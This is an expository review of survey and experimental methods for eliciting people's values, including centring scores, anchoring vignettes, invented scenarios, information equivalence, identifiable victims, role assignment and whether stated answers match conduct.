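| | Average rating | Conformity: raw | Conformity: centred | Self-direction: raw | Self-direction: centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.2 | 5.0 | −0.2 | 6.0 | +0.8 |
| Ben | 3.1 | 4.0 | +0.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 |

Ana's raw score for conformity is higher than Ben's. After centring, conformity is slightly below average among Ana's values and well above average among Ben's. The centred scores are more useful for learning which values a person would put first when they conflict, but they can't show that one person cares more about everything, which may sometimes be true. Centring also makes the scores depend on one another, much as ranking does, since raising one score raises the average and so lowers the others. It corrects only for ratings that are high or low overall. If Ben uses only the middle of the scale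 and Ana uses all of it, subtracting their averages won't make the gaps between their scores comparable.

Anchoring vignettes offer a more direct correction. Respondents rate several fictional people as well as themselves, which shows what they mean by each number. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a survey of 300 people in Britain. Participants guessed the life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, of five fictional people whose lives ranged from thriving to very hard. The person in the middle had a slightly dull job, enough money for essentials and family ties that could be closer.

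Two participants might both rate their own lives 6, while one rates the fictional person in the middle 4 and the other rates that person 7. The first participant has then rated their own life as better than that person's, and the second has rated theirs as worse. In the simplest form of the correction, a researcher replaces each self-rating with its position among that participant's ratings of the fictional people.

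This correction works only if participants understand each description in the same way and apply the same standards to the characters as to themselves. Cooper and colleagues tried to make participants' understanding more uniform by telling them to assume that the characters cared about career, relationships and fitness, regardless of what the participants themselves cared about. This would be harder to do for values. If a character reports a friend's tax fraud, some readers will see honesty and others disloyalty, so they may disagree about the character as well as the scale. Schwartz's portraits look similar to anchoring vignettes but don't provide this correction, because respondents never rate how much the person described values something.

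### Questionnaire values and everyday choices

The same people can also appear to hold different values when the format changes. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) recruited 55 Americans and analysed responses from the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Participants completed the 40 portraits and then responded to 120 scenarios, mostly everyday dilemmas from Reddit. In one, a mother learns that her ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. Each scenario came with four possible actions, written by language models to express four of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers counted how often participants chose each value, subtracted the 10% expected from random choices, and compared the results with centred questionnaire scores.

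The correlation was 0.41, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a gap between the values people declare and those they act on. It appears to compare the group's averages for the ten values, so it uses only ten data points. With so few, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, which is compatible with no relationship or a strong one. The correlation also can't show how closely each participant's two sets of answers matched.

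Five of the scenarios appeared twice, with the options in a different order. Participants gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 25% expected from picking at random. This much inconsistency would matter a lot when judging one person from a few scenarios, but most of it should average out over 47 people and more than 100 scenarios each, so it is unlikely to explain the modest correlation.

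The options themselves may explain more. Experts identified the value an action was meant to express with 91.3% accuracy, but an action can express a value and still be bad advice. In the dilemma about the girlfriend's house, one option was to propose a meeting to clarify the parents' agreement, which would appeal to many people whatever they value most. The average choices of the participants and of ten language models correlated at 0.99, as one might expect if some options were more sensible than others. Participants who wanted to do something else could skip up to three scenarios, but after that they had to choose one of the four actions.

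## What changes when the question is set in an invented world?

A researcher could also set the café question in an invented place. On the island of Orlo, Runa and Teb have harvested 90 baskets of grain together. Runa worked eight days and Teb four. Should they split the grain equally, or by days worked?

The argument for an invented setting is that respondents have no experience of it. Someone who used to wait tables, or who thinks of café workers as students earning pocket money, may let that decide her answer about Mara and Jon. She has no loyalties to Orlo's harvesters and no stereotypes about them. She may also speak more freely, since people can infer little from her view on island grain about how she treats her own colleagues.

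One argument against using an invented world is that people fill the gaps in a story with assumptions. Most respondents know roughly what $30 buys, but they have to guess whether 30 baskets will feed Teb through the winter, and anyone who guesses that he'll go hungry is answering a question about need. People may also take an invented problem less seriously and answer carelessly.

Much of the evidence comes from political scientists, who often ask the public about conflicts with invented or unnamed countries.

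### What people assume about "a democracy"

In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans to read about an unnamed country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that the country was a democracy, and others that it was not. They all then said whether the United States should use force against it.

The difference between the groups shows how much a country's form of government matters to people only if the two versions are information equivalent. That means they leave respondents with the same beliefs about everything except the feature that the researcher is varying. In symbols,

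$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every respondent } i$$

$Z$ is the version a respondent reads, and $B_i$ is her beliefs about the background, such as where the country is and whether it is an ally. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that these beliefs are similar on average across versions, because the word "democracy" can change what one group believes about the country's wealth or religion.

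Suppose the word lowers support for an attack by 10 percentage points and raises the share of people who assume the country is an American ally from 30% to 60%. If that assumption makes a person 20 points less likely to support an attack, it accounts for 6 of the 10 points (0.3 × 20), even though the story never mentioned an alliance.

Dafoe and colleagues used placebo questions to detect such assumptions. These questions ask about things that the varied feature should not affect. They asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, covering its region, wealth, religion, racial make-up, oil reserves and military spending, and its alliance, trade, investment and joint military exercises with the United States. Being a democracy today can't have given a country oil a decade ago, so if the two groups guess differently about its oil, the word "democracy" has changed more than their beliefs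 about its government.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey chose most of the questions by looking for differences between real democracies and other countries. They compared 114 characteristics of countries and kept some of those that differed most, according to *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (2015), an earlier draft of the paper. A characteristic equally common in both groups would make a poor test, because respondents would have no reason to infer it from the word "democracy".

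With the basic story, the two groups' answers differed on all ten questions. People who read that the country was a democracy thought it more likely to be rich, mostly Christian, mostly white and allied with the United States, and less likely to have large oil reserves. The gap was smallest for military spending, which differs little between real democracies and other countries. Respondents were making reasonable guesses from what they know about the world, so more careful or better-informed people would not necessarily make fewer of them.

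However, the assumptions did not create the main result. People were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the experiment, and the effect was slightly larger in the version that best controlled what they assumed. The placebo questions therefore show that the two stories differed in more ways than intended, but not how much this changed the answers. Few researchers check either point. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found that researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14% of them.

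A researcher could run the same test on the Orlo story by asking respondents, after they have divided the grain, whether they think Runa and Teb are related, whether either has children and whether 30 baskets would last the winter. If people who read the café story give different answers about Mara and Jon, those beliefs may explain any difference in how the two groups share the grain and the money. The difference would then not show that the invented setting had revealed a value hidden by the café story.

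### Controlling what people assume

The simplest remedy is to tell respondents that the story is general and doesn't concern any particular country. Dafoe and colleagues gave this instruction to a random subset of participants, but it did not noticeably reduce their assumptions. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* reports that around 20% of respondents in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine thought of specific countries despite being encouraged to think abstractly.

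A second remedy is to state the missing facts. One version of the nuclear story specified the country's military strength, its trade with the United States and whether the two were allies. This shrank the differences in what people believed about trade and alliances. It also shrank the differences in beliefs about investment and joint military exercises, which the story didn't mention but which tend to accompany trade and alliances. Beliefs about the country's region, wealth, religion, race and oil still differed as much as before.

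Adding a fact to a story can even strengthen other assumptions people make about it. Suppose a researcher sets the story in the Middle East so that people don't have to guess the region. The link between being a democracy and not having a Muslim majority is stronger there than in the world as a whole, so people may infer more about the country's religion from the word "democracy" than they did before.

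The most effective remedy was to have chance decide the feature within the story. In this version, an army officer shot at the popular president of a fragile democracy. Some people read that the president died and the army took over, others that the president and the democracy survived. Whether a bullet hits someone in the head or the shoulder has nothing to do with the country's oil or religion, so respondents had little reason to revise their other beliefs. Most of the differences became much smaller, although the earlier draft reports that detectable differences remained for region, religion and race.

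Adding a random event to a story doesn't always stop people from making other assumptions. Dafoe and colleagues also helped to test a story about whether people would accept a time-consuming promotion at a firm that helps with childcare. In the basic version, people who read about the childcare also assumed other things about the firm. In a second version, the firm awarded childcare places by lottery, and the story varied whether the respondent had won one. This reduced the differences in what people assumed but didn't remove them. Winners may have assumed that the firm offered many places, while losers may have suspected that it offered only a few for show.

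This method also narrows the question, since people's feelings about a country where one shooting could cause a coup may not apply to a stable democracy like Belgium. And a president who survives a shooting may attract sympathy unrelated to democracy. To check this, the researchers reversed the story, so that a rebel shot at a dictator whose death brought democracy. The results were similar, so sympathy for the survivor probably doesn't explain the effect.

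Questions about values pose a further difficulty because chance itself can matter morally. Suppose a researcher worries that respondents will think Teb is lazy, and so adds that the islanders drew lots to decide who worked eight days and who worked four. Nobody can now blame Teb for working less, but the lottery also changes the question. Many people think it unfair for someone to lose income through bad luck, so they have a new reason to split the grain equally.

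Naming a real place is another way to fill the gaps, since people already know a lot about it. In a related experiment that gave people selective information about a country's past foreign policy, naming the country as Iran reduced differences in what they believed about its government, among other things, but did not eliminate them. Dafoe and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when respondents know less about the place, because they then rely more on the few facts in the story. People have no loyalties to an invented country, but it is the extreme case of this problem because they have only the story and their general knowledge to work out what it is like.

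### Real and invented names

Researchers have also tested whether real names change the results. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, repeated three earlier survey experiments and varied how abstract the scenarios were:

| Topic and sample | Main comparison | What changed about the scenario | Change in the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration policy (4,039 people) | Whether a politician from the other party endorses it | Politician is famous, little known or invented | Stronger with famous politicians |
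| Trade deal (4,491 people) | Whether the United States or the other country gains more | No added detail, filler or relevant detail | Weaker with relevant detail |
| Nuclear strike (4,462 people) | Whether a conventional attack has a 45% or 90% chance of success | Country is unnamed, "Malaguay", Syria or Bolivia; text is long or short | No detectable difference between countries; weaker with the long text |

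The immigration experiment gives some support to the argument that fiction removes loyalties. The famous politicians were Donald Trump and Joe Biden, the little-known ones were the senators Mike Rounds and Tom Carper, and the invented one was "Stephen Smith", whom the researchers described as a Republican or a Democrat. People opposed the policy more when a politician from the other party endorsed it, and this effect was larger for Trump or Biden than for Smith. Researchers who want people's views on immigration rather than on Trump therefore have a reason to invent the politician. However, the little-known senators had about the same effect as Smith, so strong feelings about a person seem to matter more than whether the person exists. Smith also had a party, so the invented name did not remove partisan loyalty.

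People can apply stereotypes to invented characters too. In another experiment, Dafoe and colleagues described a fictional welfare applicant and gave her different names, such as Emily and Latoya. The name changed what people assumed about her background. Adding an assessment of her as a worker reduced the differences in beliefs about things such as her work experience and criminal convictions. But people still made different guesses about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

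In the nuclear experiment, people were more willing to use nuclear weapons when a conventional attack was less likely to succeed. The size of this effect did not detectably depend on whether the target was Syria, Bolivia, the invented Malaguay or "a foreign country". This is reassuring for political scientists, who mostly want to know whether one fact changes people's views.

This result is less reassuring for someone trying to elicit values, because Brutger and colleagues tested whether the country's name altered the effect of the success rate, not whether it altered overall support for a strike. Suppose 40% of people would support a nuclear strike on Syria at one success rate and 50% at the other, while the figures for Malaguay were 20% and 30%. The effect would be 10 points in both places, but a researcher measuring overall support would find it 20 points lower for Malaguay.

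The experiments also varied whether the introduction called the scenario hypothetical. This made no detectable difference in any of them, either to the main effects or to the answers more generally. But only the immigration experiment told some people that the scenario was real. The others compared an explicitly hypothetical scenario with one that left this implied, and most respondents could probably have guessed. So the evidence that people take hypothetical questions seriously comes mainly from one experiment about a policy endorsement. (Whether people would act as they say they would is a separate question, which comes up later.)

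Brutger and colleagues found no detectable difference between real and invented actors in how quickly people answered or how well they remembered the main facts. If people had paid less attention to the invented actors, they might have answered faster or forgotten more. This is only indirect evidence of how seriously they took the questions.

Adding detail had clearer effects. In the trade experiment, detail that could bear on the answer weakened the effect of who gained more from the deal, while filler that only made the text longer had no significant effect. The longer text in the nuclear experiment also weakened the main effect. In both experiments, people who read more context were less likely to remember the main facts, and Brutger and colleagues use this to explain the weaker effects. Forgetting is probably not the full explanation, because relevant details can also give people other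 things to care about. A smaller effect in a more detailed story might therefore mean that people weighed the main fact against other considerations, as they would have to in real life.

Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction in Experimental Design*, reached the same three conclusions from a wider range of experiments. Hypothetical wording made no substantive difference, famous names mattered in specific situations, and adding detail weakened effects.

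### Judging imagined acts

Another group of experiments seems to show that fiction makes people more lenient. In *Imagining wrong*, Sabo and Giner-Sorolla (2017) ran five experiments with 250, 375 (357 in the description of the method), 321, 348 and 484 people. Participants judged characters who did something wrong in real life, or who only imagined it, watched it in a film or did it in a video game. Some of the acts harmed other people, such as lying on a CV to get a job or shouting at a girlfriend. Others, which the researchers called violations of purity, broke norms about the body without harming anyone else, such as having sex with a dead chicken.

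These experiments varied whether the character's act was real or imagined, but not whether the question was set in fiction. Janice lies on her CV in one version and imagines doing so in the other, but she is an invented person in both. The results therefore don't show that people would judge Runa and Teb more leniently than Mara and Jon.

The experiments show that people condemned harm much less when it was imagined or fictional, while their condemnation of purity violations fell less. In the third experiment, real harmful acts had an average wrongness rating of 5.01 on a scale from 1 to 7. Real impure acts averaged 4.01, and fictional ones averaged 3.49. Because the ratings for impure acts started lower, they had less room to fall, which could have exaggerated the contrast. But in the fifth experiment, people again rated real harm worse than real impurity, yet their ratings fell to about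 2 for fictional harm and stayed near the middle of the scale for fictional impurity. Having less room to fall can't explain why fictional harm ended up with a lower rating than fictional impurity.

The rating for harm drops because the content of the scenario changes. If Janice lies on her CV, better-qualified applicants miss out on a job, but nobody loses anything if she only imagines lying. The lower rating therefore doesn't show that people are more relaxed about fiction.

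Impure acts are harder to explain in this way, since the real ones had no obvious victim either. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla argue that people see an interest in such acts as a sign of bad character, even if the person never carries them out. In the fourth experiment, judgements of the character, together with beliefs about whether the fiction would corrupt him or lead him to do the same in real life, statistically accounted for all of the difference between real and fictional impurity, but only part of the difference for harm. The fifth experiment found no support for another explanation, that people assume those who enjoy impure fiction secretly want to do the real thing. The researchers measured these beliefs but did not manipulate them, so the results fit the explanation about character but do not prove it. Participants might also decide that an act is wrong first and then think worse of the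 person who imagined it.

Emotions followed a similar pattern. Across the last three experiments, fiction reduced anger about harm much more than anger about impurity, while disgust fell by about the same small amount for both. Among the types of fiction, video games generally reduced condemnation most and imagination least, perhaps because a person's own thoughts seem to reveal more about him than a game somebody else designed. All the participants were students in England or people living in the United States, and views about impure thoughts differ between cultures.

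The "real life" versions are more relevant to Orlo. Participants knew Janice only as a character in a questionnaire, yet they condemned her for cheating other applicants, who were also fictional. They seem to have judged the cheating as if the people it harmed were real. If respondents do the same with Orlo, they may still care whether Teb eats, even though he is invented.

### Stories that people don't accept

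An invented world gives researchers more freedom over the facts, but readers still have to believe them. Dafoe and colleagues point out that each added detail raises the chance of an implausible combination, such as a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. They call this the plausibility constraint. It applies to random events too, since they couldn't think of a believable accident that would turn a country like Belgium into one like Egypt.

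A slightly odd detail may do little harm. Brutger and colleagues set the nuclear experiment in either Syria, which fit the scenario, or Bolivia, which they included because it did not, and the main effect was about the same for both. But a reader who finds Bolivia an unlikely target can still accept that a conventional attack there has a 45% chance of success. Disbelief is more serious when it concerns a fact that the answer depends on, such as that chance of success.

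In the Push version of the trolley problem, the reader has to accept that one man's body will stop a runaway vehicle. Somebody who doubts this may refuse to push him because she expects six people to die instead of five. A researcher would record her as rejecting the sacrifice of one person to save others, although she may have no objection to it when it works. Telling her to assume that the plan will succeed may help, but she would have to set aside what she knows about trolleys, and she may not manage it. A better check is to ask her afterwards what she thought would happen. If the people who refuse are also the people who expected the push to fail, their answers reflect their beliefs about physics as well as their values.

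Readers can also accept a story's facts but reject its moral claims. David Hume noticed this in the eighteenth century, and philosophers now call it imaginative resistance. A respondent will accept that grain on Orlo grows overnight. But if the story adds that on Orlo it is right for strong people to take grain from weak ones, she will probably read this as what the islanders believe, and still think they are wrong. Genre might affect how much of the story she accepts, since readers expect different things from a myth, a satire and a crime novel. A researcher who wants to know what people would value in a different society therefore can't just stipulate that society's morality. It is safer to change the facts, for example by making grain so plentiful that nobody needs to work, and ask respondents what would then be fair.

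## What do narrative detail, characters and an assigned role add?

The café story adds names, an emergency and Mara's agreement to the bare question about tips. A longer version could describe his father's collapse, tell the day from Mara's side or put the respondent in charge of the café. These additions would affect different judgements, and they wouldn't all push answers the same way:

| Addition | Example | Judgement it could move | Likely direction |
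|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid detail | Jon's father lies grey-faced on the kitchen floor | How serious the emergency was | Equal split |
| Identifiable person | "Jon" instead of "the other worker" | How much the respondent wants to help him | Equal split, if only Jon has a name |
| Cause | Jon left for a football match, not the hospital | Whether he is to blame for working less | By hours |
| Consequence | Jon can't pay his rent this month | Who needs the money more | Equal split |
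| Point of view | Mara describes running the café alone | How hard she had to work | By hours |
| Role with duties | The respondent manages the café | What a manager owes the staff | Whatever rule the café already has |

The directions are guesses that a researcher would have to test. Adding the cause or the consequence changes the content, because blame and need bear on what is fair. A name adds almost nothing that bears on fairness, so a change in answers caused by the name alone looks more like a framing effect. Vivid detail falls in between, since it can also tell readers how bad things were. A point of view or a role can change the question, because a respondent may think an equal split is fairest and still think a manager should stick to the rules.

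### Absorption in a story

People can become so absorbed in a story that they picture the events, feel for the characters and stop noticing the room around them. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this transportation. In experiments they published in 2000, students read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with views the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and found fewer false notes in the text. Presenting the story as fact rather than fiction made little difference.

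One explanation is that readers who are busy imagining events have less attention left for objections. But people who already share a story's outlook may also become absorbed in it more easily, so this correlation doesn't show that absorption changed anyone's mind.

Better evidence that stories persuade comes from experiments that compare people who saw a story with people who didn't. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled such experiments in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.19 between seeing a story and holding the attitudes it promoted. That is equivalent to a d of about 0.4, which falls between the corrected and uncorrected averages for positive and negative wording.

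The stories researchers use to elicit values might persuade readers, though they aren't usually meant to. If Jon seems devoted and Mara petty, some readers will decide that an emergency should never cost anyone money, and the researcher will then record a view that the story produced.

### Details that carry no information

Even irrelevant details can change how people answer a question. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, studied this using a factual question, so they could calculate how people should respond. In a University of Siena laboratory, 379 participants judged which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, or solved an equivalent puzzle about coloured balls. They stated a probability at the start and again after each of ten pieces of information, and earned more the closer their estimates were to the truth.

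Participants knew that each round's clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the real thief, a 30% chance of pointing to the innocent suspect, and a 25% chance of pointing to neither. A clue that points to a suspect therefore multiplies the odds that he is guilty by 0.45/0.30, or 1.5. If someone starts at 50% and the first two clues point to the same man, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. A clue that points to neither suspect is equally likely whoever did it, so the estimate should stay at 69%.

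The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions, which differed in what they saw in the uninformative rounds:

| Version | Uninformative rounds | How often people changed their estimate | Average change | People who tended to reset to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story (128 people) | A detail of the investigation | 76.3% | 14.2 points | 36.7% |
| Same story, no empty details (112) | A message that there was no new information | 61.7% | 5.1 points | 8.9% |
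| Coloured balls (139) | A white ball | 63.6% | 10.3 points | 21.6% |

After an uninformative detail, many people returned their estimate to exactly 50%. When the next informative one arrived, they generally updated from 50% rather than from their earlier estimate.

Resets almost disappeared when plain messages replaced the empty details in the same story, so the story alone did not cause them. White balls also caused resets without any story. People seem to reset because they treat anything presented as a clue as meaningful, and stories are full of details that look like clues. However, the plain messages also reminded people that they had learned nothing, which may explain some of the drop in resets.

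The experiment was about beliefs, so it doesn't show that irrelevant details change what people value. But judgements of fairness often depend on beliefs. A reader who is fairly sure that Jon's emergency was genuine might become less sure after reading two irrelevant sentences about the hospital car park, and then give him less money.

### One child or many

Charities often tell donors about one child instead of giving them statistics about thousands. The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more to a specific person than to people described only by numbers.

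The best-known demonstration is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). In the first experiment, the researchers approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre and paid them $5 for an unrelated survey. Each person then got a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave facts about starvation in Africa, while others showed a picture of a little girl with a short description of her. People who got the facts gave an average of $1.17, and those who got the girl's picture and description gave $2.83, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.9.

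Another group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 when given the facts. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to the girl. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so the original gap doesn't show whether people were giving too much to one child or too little to the rest.

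People who saw the girl did not report feeling significantly more upset, touched or sympathetic than people who read the facts, although the researchers had expected sympathy to explain the gap. Feelings and donations were more closely correlated among those who saw the girl without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39), but with about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

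The letters also differed in more than whether the victim was identifiable, since only one had a photograph and a single child's story. An earlier paper, *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003), separated identifiability from such details more cleanly. Participants who had kept their money could share it with others who had lost theirs, and knew the recipient only by a number. They gave more when the experimenters had already drawn the number than when the draw was about to happen. In a second experiment, people gave more towards a house for a needy family when they read that the family "has been selected" rather than "will be selected", although nobody learned which family it was.

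Later evidence is much less favourable. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Save the Children experiments, by Maier and colleagues (2024), which it records as failed. With about 1,000 participants, they found that identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, compared with 6% in the original experiment. Even the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.3%, corresponds to a d of about 0.1.

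Lake (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that a VU Amsterdam review of research on giving also found that the effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report (a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results). The registered report may be the replication by Maier and colleagues, in which case it shouldn't count twice. A related technique, asking donors to think about helping one person before they decide how many to help, did hold up.

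*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), which tests whether language models favour identifiable victims, still calls this effect one of the most robust findings in moral psychology. But on the current evidence, calling a café worker "Jon" probably won't change many people's answers. If people answer the story and the bare question differently, his father's emergency is more likely to be the reason.

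### Point of view and role

A researcher can ask what respondents would do, what they should do, or what someone else should do. In 2008 the philosophers Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz varied who was at the switch in the trolley problem. When students imagined themselves at the switch, 65% said it was permissible to divert the trolley, compared with 90% when they imagined a stranger there. People may be more troubled by killing someone when they imagine doing it themselves, or they may hold themselves to a stricter standard.

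Neither version asked students what they would do. People answering "Would you?" may predict how nerves, courage and self-interest would affect them, as well as make a moral judgement. A person can believe that diverting the trolley is right and still predict that she would freeze. If a researcher asks one group "What would you do?" and another "What should this person do?", their answers could differ because of the change from "you" to "this person" or the change from "would" to "should". To separate the two effects, the researcher needs four groups, one for each combination of person and verb.

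Dilemmas about self-driving cars show self-interest more clearly. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported in 2016 that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Players of the Moral Machine judged every crash as observers, so their answers may be a poor guide to which car they would buy.

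Noa Kallioinen and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge car dilemmas as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. People in the pedestrian's role preferred to save themselves when the alternative was to endanger the car's occupants, but showed no such preference when the alternative was to endanger other pedestrians. If they were purely self-interested, they would have preferred to save themselves in both cases. Perhaps taking the pedestrian's role made people more aware of a principle they already held, such as that those who use a car should bear its risks.

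A role can bring duties as well as a point of view. If the respondent answers as the café's manager, she may have to follow what the staff agreed, treat next week's workers the same way and avoid favouring friends. She might split the money by hours for these reasons even if she thinks an equal split is fairer. The same ambiguity arises in CrowdKing, where participants answered as a ruler. A researcher who assigns a role can reduce it by asking both what the manager should do and what the respondent thinks would be fairest.

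### Choosing between whole lives

Some researchers use stories to have people weigh many things together. One survey is designed to measure how much money people would give up for an extra year of life. Its registration, *Living Large or Long*, explains that economists typically estimate this from the compensation people get for taking very small risks of death. People are bad at judging such risks, so the survey shows them two complete lives and asks which they would prefer for themselves.

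For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a research assistant wrote 28 life stories of fictional Americans, mostly three to five paragraphs long, covering work, family, friends, hobbies and death. One story follows a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied the person's income, age at death (from 60 to 90) and year of birth, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. Each respondent chose between the two lives in each of six pairs, taking a median of 2.2 minutes per pair. Many did so again about four weeks later. After exclusions and weighting to match the US population, the analysis covered 2,907 people and 29,748 choices.

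One pair came up in both rounds, and people chose the same life 74% of the time. Since tossing a coin would give 50%, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.49. Suppose that people answer at random a share $q$ of the time and otherwise follow a fixed preference. Only when both answers follow the preference do they agree more often than chance, so

$$r = (1-q)^2$$

With $r = 0.49$, $q$ is about 0.30, so people behaved as if they were guessing in 30% of their choices. That is a lot of noise in one person's answer, but it matters less in averages over thousands of choices. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. Allowing for the noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that about 80% of people prefer the more popular life in a typical pair.

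People's choices depended on income, length of life and hardship at work, as one would expect if people were reading carefully. Their choices also depended on which story came first. The sentence about good health had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

As a further check, the researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. Its choices matched a given person's about 66% of the time, more often than another person's choices did, partly because the model answered more consistently. It made these choices before the survey results were public, so it can't have copied them. This is good evidence that the choices follow a shared pattern, but weaker evidence that the pattern reflects what people want from life, because the model learned from human writing and its choices could reflect readers' taste for an appealing story. Abdel Haq and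 colleagues accept that the model may be reproducing people's biases as well as their preferences.

Random variation also doesn't stop readers from making the assumptions discussed earlier. If the folk musician earns more in one version, readers may infer that she was more talented or more popular. Researchers would then attribute the effect of her perceived success to the extra income.

### Stories that people act out or finish

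In a role-playing game, respondents help create the story. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play*, used one to study attitudes to digital privacy. Ten people aged 21 to 66 played in two groups, led by a researcher who narrated events and voiced the minor characters. In one scenario, agents apparently working for a ministry invited players to enter a prize draw and asked for personal information. Players could refuse, give a secondary email address or give everything requested.

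Players kept diaries of their decisions, feelings and disagreements, and afterwards talked about similar experiences in real life. One player had refused in the game to report a phishing scam to the police, and explained that the authorities had once ignored a similar report. The distrust behind the refusal would not have been visible from the choice alone.

A few days later, players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a bar for a discount. The researchers gave the model GPT-4o different information about each player and had it predict the answers:

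| What the model received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Full records of the game and discussion, with guidance on anthropology | 80% |
| The same records, without the guidance | 70% |
| Yes-or-no summaries of players' choices, with the guidance | 63% |
| The same summaries, without the guidance or background on the game | 41% |

The richer records helped, but they included players' ages, jobs, digital habits and real-life experiences, so an ordinary interview might have worked as well. The comparison with yes-or-no answers is also somewhat biased against questionnaires, because the researchers inferred those answers from what happened in the game instead of asking the players. Tossing a coin would get about 50% right, so 41% is a poor baseline, and the researchers don't report how well the model would have done by always predicting the most common answer. Players also made decisions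 after group discussion, and one anxious player tended to go along with the others, so some of the recorded choices may have reflected the group's views more than the individual's.

Another method is to start a story and let people finish it. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) wrote about two parents who return to work and shop online for a robot nanny. The story breaks off as they consider its personality, skin colour and gender. Six volunteers took part in interviews or writing tasks, and a workshop group designed the shop's list of options together, so they could pool ideas without agreeing on one robot. Interviews brought out more of people's reasons, while writers said more about what happened after the purchase.

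From these answers, Liao and Muller identified values such as trust, accountability, family traditions and the child's social development. Participants differed widely over how much independence and privacy they wanted from the robot. This method is useful for finding concerns that a questionnaire might omit, but the researchers did not test whether a plain question would have raised the same ones. Their story also gave hints, such as the detail that the parents copied their friends' choices, which Liao and Muller included to make people think about their own values in relation to other people's.

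An unfinished story also lets participants give answers the researchers didn't plan for. In another story, the owner of an apple orchard had to choose between robot pickers and migrant workers. Some participants refused to choose and suggested employing people for the most expensive varieties and using robots for the rest.

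## Do answers to hypothetical scenarios match what people do?

Suppose the café respondent says that Mara and Jon should split the tips equally. A year later she manages a café herself, a waiter leaves early for a family emergency, and she pays him by the hour. Researchers use conduct like this to check what people tell them, because people usually have to give something up to act on an answer but not to state it. Values are also supposed to guide behaviour, so a person's values should affect at least some of what she does.

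Her decision doesn't prove that her answer was wrong, though. The question may have been a bad one, for instance if it left out that the staff had already agreed on a rule. She may have meant what she said and then given in when the other waiter complained, which would be weakness of will. The circumstances may also differ, if this waiter has an emergency every Saturday. (Whether her conduct has a better claim than her answer to be called her value is a separate question, which comes up later.)

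How well answers match conduct also depends on whether researchers compare averages or individuals. Suppose 80 of 100 people say they would split the tips equally, and 80 of the same 100 later do so. The averages match. But even if people's answers had nothing to do with their conduct, about 68 of the 100 would do what they said by chance, 64 by splitting equally and 4 by not doing so.

### Paying to spare a stranger pain

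FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, tested whether people would let a stranger suffer for money. Twenty participants each met another volunteer, felt a mild sample shock and received a £20 note. In each of 20 rounds, they could spend up to £1 to weaken a painful shock to the volunteer, and spending the full £1 cancelled it. After each decision, they watched the volunteer's hand on video. They would keep whatever was left at the end, multiplied by a random factor of up to ten. The volunteer was really working for the researchers, and the videos showed shocks recorded earlier.

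Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do. On average they kept £1.53 of the £20, while people who faced the real decision kept £12.52 (d = 2.05). Everyone in the real version kept some of the money. Yet when the researchers described the experiment to 88 other people, 74% predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

However, the two groups answered different questions. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. The published average and standard deviation (£5.43) are almost exactly what would result if 24 people spent all £20 and two kept it. In the real version, people spent an average of 37p a round, so most of them bought some relief for the volunteer. Someone who thought it fair to give up half the money to prevent half the pain could do that in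 the laboratory, but not in the written version.

FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more hypothetical versions, each closer to the real one:

| Version | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 26 | Answered one question |
| Longer text | 63 | Read a more detailed description |
| Round by round | 18 | Made 20 decisions on a computer |
| Near-real | 15 | Also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock |
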